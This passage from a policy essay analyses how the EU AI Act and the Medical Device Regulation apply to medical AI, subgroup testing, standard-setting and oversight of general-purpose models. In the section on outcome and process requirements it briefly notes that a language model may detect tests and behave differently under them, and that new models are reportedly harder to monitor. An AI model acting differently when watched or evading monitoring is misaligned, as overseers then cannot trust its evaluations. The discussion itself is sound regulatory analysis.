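The 2026 amendment also gave the comparison legal force. An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR, but not directly to products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

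The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products under Section A laws, on two conditions:

1. the Section A law contains requirements that protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question;
2. the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must specify which duties the Commission is limiting, for which AI systems, how far and on what conditions.

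The test applies to each requirement separately, so showing that the MDR is stricter overall would not satisfy it. The MDR's clinical evaluation may be far more demanding than anything in the AI Act, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a logging requirement.

Based on the table above, technical documentation and quality management are good candidates for a limitation, as is the part of Article 9 that deals with health and safety. Even there, the Commission would need to keep the duty to set test thresholds in advance, or find its equivalent in the MDR. Logging and most of human oversight are poor candidates. Data governance is the hardest case, because defenders of the MDR can argue that its general requirements already cover biased data.

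### A weak result hidden in a good average

Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and the maker's target is to detect 85 per cent of them.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Subgroup | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87% |

The program passes by two points. But it is four times as likely to miss a patient in the subgroup as one in the main group, and the subgroup accounts for nearly a third of the missed cases despite being a tenth of the patients.

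With the main group at 90 per cent, detection in the subgroup could fall as low as 40 per cent and the program would still meet the overall target of 85 per cent. An overall target protects smaller groups even less. If the subgroup made up only 5 per cent of patients, the program could miss every one of them and still pass, at 85.5 per cent.

It is also hard to measure how well a program works for a small group. If a study includes only ten patients from the group, a program that really detects 60 per cent of cases would detect eight or more of the ten about one time in six. The maker might then report a detection rate of 80 per cent in good faith. With 100 such patients, the estimate would usually be within about ten points of the true rate, so the maker has to deliberately recruit enough patients from the group.

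No GSPR requires results by subgroup. GSPR 15.1 requires sufficient accuracy for the intended purpose, and the maker can cite the overall figure of 87 per cent. GSPR 1 offers a stronger basis for objecting, because it requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. If doctors without the program would have found 75 per cent of cases in the subgroup, and relying on it lowers that to 60 per cent, the program makes those patients worse off. A notified body could refuse certification for that reason, but only if somebody had calculated the subgroup figure.

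Poor performance in a subgroup is also a foreseeable hazard of learned models, so the maker should list it under GSPR 3 and control it as GSPR 4 requires. A good notified body might also treat subgroup testing as part of the state of the art under GSPR 17.2. The GSPRs can therefore catch the problem, but they rely on the maker and the notified body to think of checking for it.

MDCG's guidance supports both sides of this argument. It acknowledges that the MDR's requirements "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", but it interprets the MDR's rules on clinical evidence as requiring data that represent the intended patients, and it expects makers to look for subgroups in which a model does worse. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, which puts the industry's case, points out that a maker of AI software for finding cancer in tissue samples must already show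 clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. The paper doesn't discuss bias as such, but by its reasoning, a program that works poorly for a group of patients should fail the MDR's existing checks.

Medical AI should be monitored for bias. None of the vendors in Fehr and colleagues' survey had publicly described such monitoring, though some may have done it privately.

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses the subgroup directly. It requires the maker to examine the data for bias and to use data with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom hospitals will use the system. Under Article 13, the instructions should also give the system's performance for particular groups when appropriate. These requirements would make the maker look for a problem like the subgroup's 60 per cent detection rate, but neither article sets a minimum rate, so the MDR provides better grounds for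 calling it unacceptable.

This suggests that the Commission can't properly use Article 2(13) to stop Article 10 from applying to medical devices under the MDR as currently written. The first condition depends on requirements in the Section A law itself, and MDCG's sensible advice on subgroups is only guidance. An explicit requirement in the MDR would change this conclusion.

### Section A or Section B

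The European Commission had already proposed a more drastic solution in December 2025, when its proposal to reform the MDR included moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's product list to Section B. The Commission described the reform as complementary to EU policy on AI because the reform's tools serve the same objectives. Its evaluation of the device laws had found high and often disproportionate compliance costs in an industry where about 90 per cent of companies are small or medium-sized.

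If legislators adopt the move, very little of the AI Act will apply directly to these products. Medical AI would still count as high-risk, but the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 would bind its makers only if legislators wrote them into the device laws. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, also concluded that most of the Act's rules would no longer apply to AI devices.

Lawmakers decided first on the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill to simplify the AI Act. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). According to MedTech Europe, Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the laws for each sector, while the Council wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly.

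The Council's position prevailed in the deal of May 2026. Devices stayed in Section A, but their makers got another year, until 2 August 2028, to meet the high-risk requirements (Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it became law in July.

That didn't settle the matter, because the MDR reform was still pending. MedTech Europe responded to the May deal by calling the reform the "critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee voted on the reform and, as RAPS reported, largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. The full Parliament has yet to vote, and must then agree a text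 with the Council, whose members defended Section A only months ago.

### The case for each side

MedTech Europe argues that the risk from medical AI cannot be separated from the device. For instance, either a bad sensor or a bad algorithm in a glucose monitor can lead to the wrong dose of insulin, so it makes sense to manage them together. MedTech Europe adds that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would duplicate the MDR process "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

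The first point is sound, but it supports a single assessment, which Section A already allows. The second is too strong, because searching for the subgroup in the example above is a meaningful safety check and no GSPR expressly requires it. The industry's complaint about timing and cost is better founded, since small companies would have to interpret a second law before its standards exist. The postponement to 2028 partly addresses this problem, and Article 2(13) could address more of it.

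Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, takes the opposite view. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written while Parliament was preparing its position on the Omnibus, warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful high-risk obligations. It also rejected the proposed remedy of mirroring the AI Act's requirements in the device laws.

Its warning is accurate about the AI Act but mostly omits what would remain. A notified body would still examine the mammography program, and the maker would still need clinical evidence. Mirroring could also work, because a new GSPR on training data would bind makers just as firmly as Article 10 does. The danger is that devices could leave Section A before the new requirements are in force, creating a gap of uncertain length.

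The testing bodies object to the procedure as well as the substance. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, published as health ministers met in Dublin in September 2026, accused the reform's supporters of reopening a question that Parliament and the Council had settled in May. Legislators are entitled to change their minds, and the Commission made this proposal before the May deal, but makers and notified bodies can't prepare efficiently for 2028 if the applicable law changes every few months.

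Medical AI is better placed in Section A for now. The main argument for moving it to Section B is that the AI Act and the MDR duplicate some duties. Article 2(13) can remove those duplicates one at a time while keeping the requirements on data governance, logging and human oversight. Moving medical devices to Section B would end that process, because Article 2(13) applies only to Section A laws. Section B would become a reasonable choice once the MDR had binding requirements on those three subjects, and a single law would then be easier to follow.

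The maker of the mammography program can't put off its record-keeping until the outcome is known. If it plans to launch in 2028, it is probably collecting training images now. Recording each image's origin and the relevant characteristics of the patient takes little effort now and may be impossible later. The maker will need those records to find any subgroup of patients for whom the program performs poorly, whichever law ends up requiring the search.

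## Writing such requirements for other AI, including general-purpose models

Anyone who writes requirements like the GSPRs for other kinds of AI has to decide what to judge, whether to prescribe outcomes or processes, who supplies the technical detail and who checks compliance. The MDR's approach works fairly well for AI that does a single task. It works less well for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because they can do many tasks and companies can build them into many products.

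### What to judge

Under the GSPRs, a product is judged against its intended purpose. A program that looks for cracks in railway track has such a purpose, so its maker can say which cracks it should find and in what weather, then test it under those conditions.

A product built on a language model can have an intended purpose too, if its maker narrows the product's use enough. VDE's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) announced that Prof. Valmed, an assistant for health professionals, had received a class IIb certificate from a notified body. VDE, a German engineering association, had worked with the company. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the product searches a database of validated medical sources and gives answers with references, so an assessor can check whether the answers match the sources.

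A worried parent may ask a general chatbot the same question. Its maker describes it as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice. Without a medical purpose, the chatbot normally falls outside the MDR, and no GSPR applies. GSPR 3 covers foreseeable misuse, but only of products that are already devices. The company with the narrow, documented product therefore has to produce clinical evidence that the company with the broader product does not.

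Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation quoted by EKFZ for Digital Health, has called on authorities to enforce existing law against unsafe language-model apps. Enforcement would help where a maker advertises medical uses, but not where it avoids doing so.

An intended purpose is hard to define even for specialised medical models. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe the MDR's process as "forward-walking" because the maker states a clear purpose and then works through the risks. They argue that makers of language models should reason backwards, starting from the people who might use the model and the hazards that could follow.

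A drafter could go further and judge products by how people actually use them. Chatbot companies can estimate how many conversations concern medicine, so a law could treat a common use as an intended one once the company knows about it. But a chatbot has hundreds of common uses, and no company could run a clinical evaluation for each. Some companies would block medical questions, including those the chatbot answers well. Limiting the rule to uses that are both common and dangerous would be more workable.

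The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet them by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Under it, companies must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. A company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

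The code replaces the intended purpose with a list of hazards. This makes sense for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since that danger exists whatever the company says the model is for. But if a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a child, the error is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, and the chatbot isn't a medical device either. A drafter needs requirements for the model that cover hazards arising wherever people use it, and requirements for the finished product that cover its common and dangerous uses.

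### Outcome or process

Outcome requirements let companies find better methods, but they depend on a measurement that predicts how the product will behave in use. Such measurements exist for AI on narrow tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known and the test resembles normal use, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

Rare harms are the first difficulty with general-purpose models. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one in a million of them, it gives dangerous advice 100 times a day. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. Those conversations would have to resemble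 real ones, and somebody would have to judge the answers.

Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers search for a prompt that gets past the safeguards and then reuse it. Testers can prove that a safeguard fails by finding such a prompt, but they can't prove that none exists.

Products can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen fraudulently installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model may also pick up cues that distinguish a test from real use, without anyone programming it to. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that their new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

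Process requirements avoid some of these problems because an assessor can check today whether a company ran a test or appointed a risk manager. But they aren't always clear. One commitment in the code of practice requires companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that commitment, and includes a detailed checklist.

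On the pattern of GSPRs 1 and 2, a requirement for a general-purpose model might read:

> 1. The model shall perform as its provider declares and be safe in its declared and reasonably foreseeable uses. Any remaining risks shall be acceptable when weighed against the benefits and compatible with a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art.
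> 2. The provider shall reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio.

Much of this wording has no agreed test yet.

| Words | Can an assessor test them now? |
|---|---|
| "performance that its provider declares" | Mostly, if the provider declares specific tasks and scores |
| "reasonably foreseeable uses" | No; the list has no natural end, though records of use would show the common ones |
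| "safe" | Only in part; tests can find failures but can't rule out rare ones |
| "acceptable when weighed against the benefits" | No; there is no common measure of benefit and risk across uses |
| "generally acknowledged state of the art" | In part; companies share some methods but disagree about which safeguards are enough |
| "as far as possible without making the benefit-risk ratio worse" | No, because nobody can calculate the ratio |

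The wording about benefits is the hardest to adapt to other AI. A patient who gets a pacemaker bears the risk of surgery and also gets the benefit. A model that writes software may help a programmer in one country and a criminal in another who wants to break into a hospital's computers. GSPR 1 provides no method for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

Paragraph 2 has the same problem. If a company makes its chatbot refuse more medical questions, it prevents some bad answers but also withholds some good ones. The company would have to measure both effects to know where its duty ends.

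A testable version would be narrower:

> For each hazard listed in the annex, the provider shall set a limit before testing, obtain the authority's approval of that limit, and test the model with and without its safeguards. The provider shall not release the model if the results with safeguards exceed the limit.

This requirement resembles the code of practice, except that the authority must approve the limit, because a company could otherwise choose one it was sure to meet. It is mainly a process requirement and doesn't consider benefits. The drafter should still keep the broad version above it, as a general duty that an authority could use when a model causes serious harm that nobody had listed. But the broad version would be a poor basis for approving models before release.

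### Who supplies the detail

If the law stays broad, someone has to write the detailed requirements. The AI Act mainly assigns this to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and later extended it to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To save time, the two bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well. The committee will then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so a valid objection may have to wait until the standard is in use.

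So far, only one standard supports a presumption of conformity. EN 18286, on quality management, has done so since the Commission published its reference on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It mainly supports Article 17, which covers how a company organises its work, so it says little about how accurate a system must be or how representative its data must be. The committee sent out a draft on risk management for enquiry in May 2026. Publication dates for other drafts run into 2027, with cybersecurity due in January, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and logging in late May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*.

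The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, apply from 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard is adopted on time and reaches the Journal as quickly, makers will have about three months to use it before the duties begin.

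Adopting an international standard would have been quicker, but such standards do not always fit the law. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on AI management, for Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard and the Act understand "risk" differently. The dispute over ISO 14971 arose from a similar mismatch.

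The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't see whom the experts represent. Citing a questionnaire, the Commission replied that more than half of JTC 21's experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or academia. But it has no official figures and no access to the experts' professional affiliations. The "independent" experts may include consultants, and the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

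The Commission's other points are stronger. Standards need industry expertise, and ANEC, a consumer group that receives EU money for standards work, has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

A better-balanced committee would still face questions that aren't technical, such as how much worse a recruitment program may perform for one ethnic group than for another. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the law. Defining "sufficiently representative" data with a figure would interpret the law, but omitting the figure would let each company choose its own. Legislators should settle such questions themselves, at least by setting the largest acceptable gap in performance, and let the committee decide how to measure it.

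Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building, and the case depended on a harmonised standard. The Court held that such a standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the final text.

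In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided in 2024, two non-profits sought free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that affects them.

The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. In November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more openness (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). The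 narrow reading is legally plausible, but it guarantees public access only after the important choices have been made.

The Commission could make those choices itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, which, like harmonised standards, give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reason was that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. That is a good reason to let a committee decide how to test a system, but not how much discrimination is acceptable.

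The code of practice is a third option. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and it was ready within a year. It gives no presumption of conformity, but companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. This is probably the better arrangement for a field that changes every few months, because a code is easier to replace than a standard that a whole industry's certificates depend on.

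### Who checks

Under the MDR, the manufacturer of a riskier device chooses and pays a notified body. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, showed how this can fail. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone described in its documents. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but didn't test the implants or examine the purchase records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

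In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the old directive did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. The MDR now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. That interval is far too long for AI, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the chatbot's name. An auditor needs to be able to test the version the public is using, without warning, and compare it with the one the company documented.

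PIP was a deliberate fraud, so it is poor evidence of how well the system handles honest companies. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) offer broader evidence from the old directives in a cohort study in the *BMJ*. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marks between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27 per cent of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the US. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they found that the rate was 2.9 times as high in the EU-first group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

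The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a public agency that reviews applications itself, and it also demanded stronger evidence that high-risk devices worked. The study can't separate the effects of these two factors. Companies may also have taken their riskier devices to the EU first. The study didn't measure how much European patients gained from earlier access.

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that the MDR's stricter rules had made devices safer, though at high cost, and described how the remaining problems make each other worse. Slow, fragmented designation of notified bodies reduces capacity and makes oversight uneven, so notified bodies assess similar devices differently. Incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence then delays certificates further. The 2026 implementing regulation on notified bodies, most of which applies from February 2027, responds to these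 differences in assessment, according to GMP Publishing's *EU Commission Implementing Regulation on QM and Conformity Assessment Activities*.

AI regulators could easily repeat this sequence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, citing late national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason. A law that requires outside assessments before there are enough qualified assessors will lead to queues, superficial assessments or another postponement.

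Some researchers would rather have a public agency approve the most capable models. In *Safe before sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2023) proposed oversight modelled on the FDA's, in which developers would have to prove safety at several approval gates and give the regulator access to their models. This would stop companies from choosing their own assessors and rightly put the burden of proof on developers. But the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, based on trials with a measurable result, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent of either. An agency could sensibly approve models against limits for listed hazards, as in the narrower requirement above, but it could not certify a model as safe in general.

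The EU currently relies mostly on companies' own evidence for these models. The code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation but allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can demand information, test models itself and ultimately have a model withdrawn from the market. An open letter that Uuk summarises argues that the strictest duties still rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. This is reasonable, because the power to test models is of little use without staff who can do the testing.

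The US has begun with external auditors for AI companies. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

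This order has some merit, because auditors need time to learn how a company works and their early findings could improve the standards. For the first month, though, they can check only whether a company follows its own rules, with no common minimum against which to judge those rules. The companies also choose their auditors, as device makers choose notified bodies, but a notified body needs a member state's designation and can refuse a certificate that the maker must have to sell its device. An auditor under a voluntary accord has no comparable power, so if it finds a serious fault, the company can lawfully release the model anyway unless another law prevents it.
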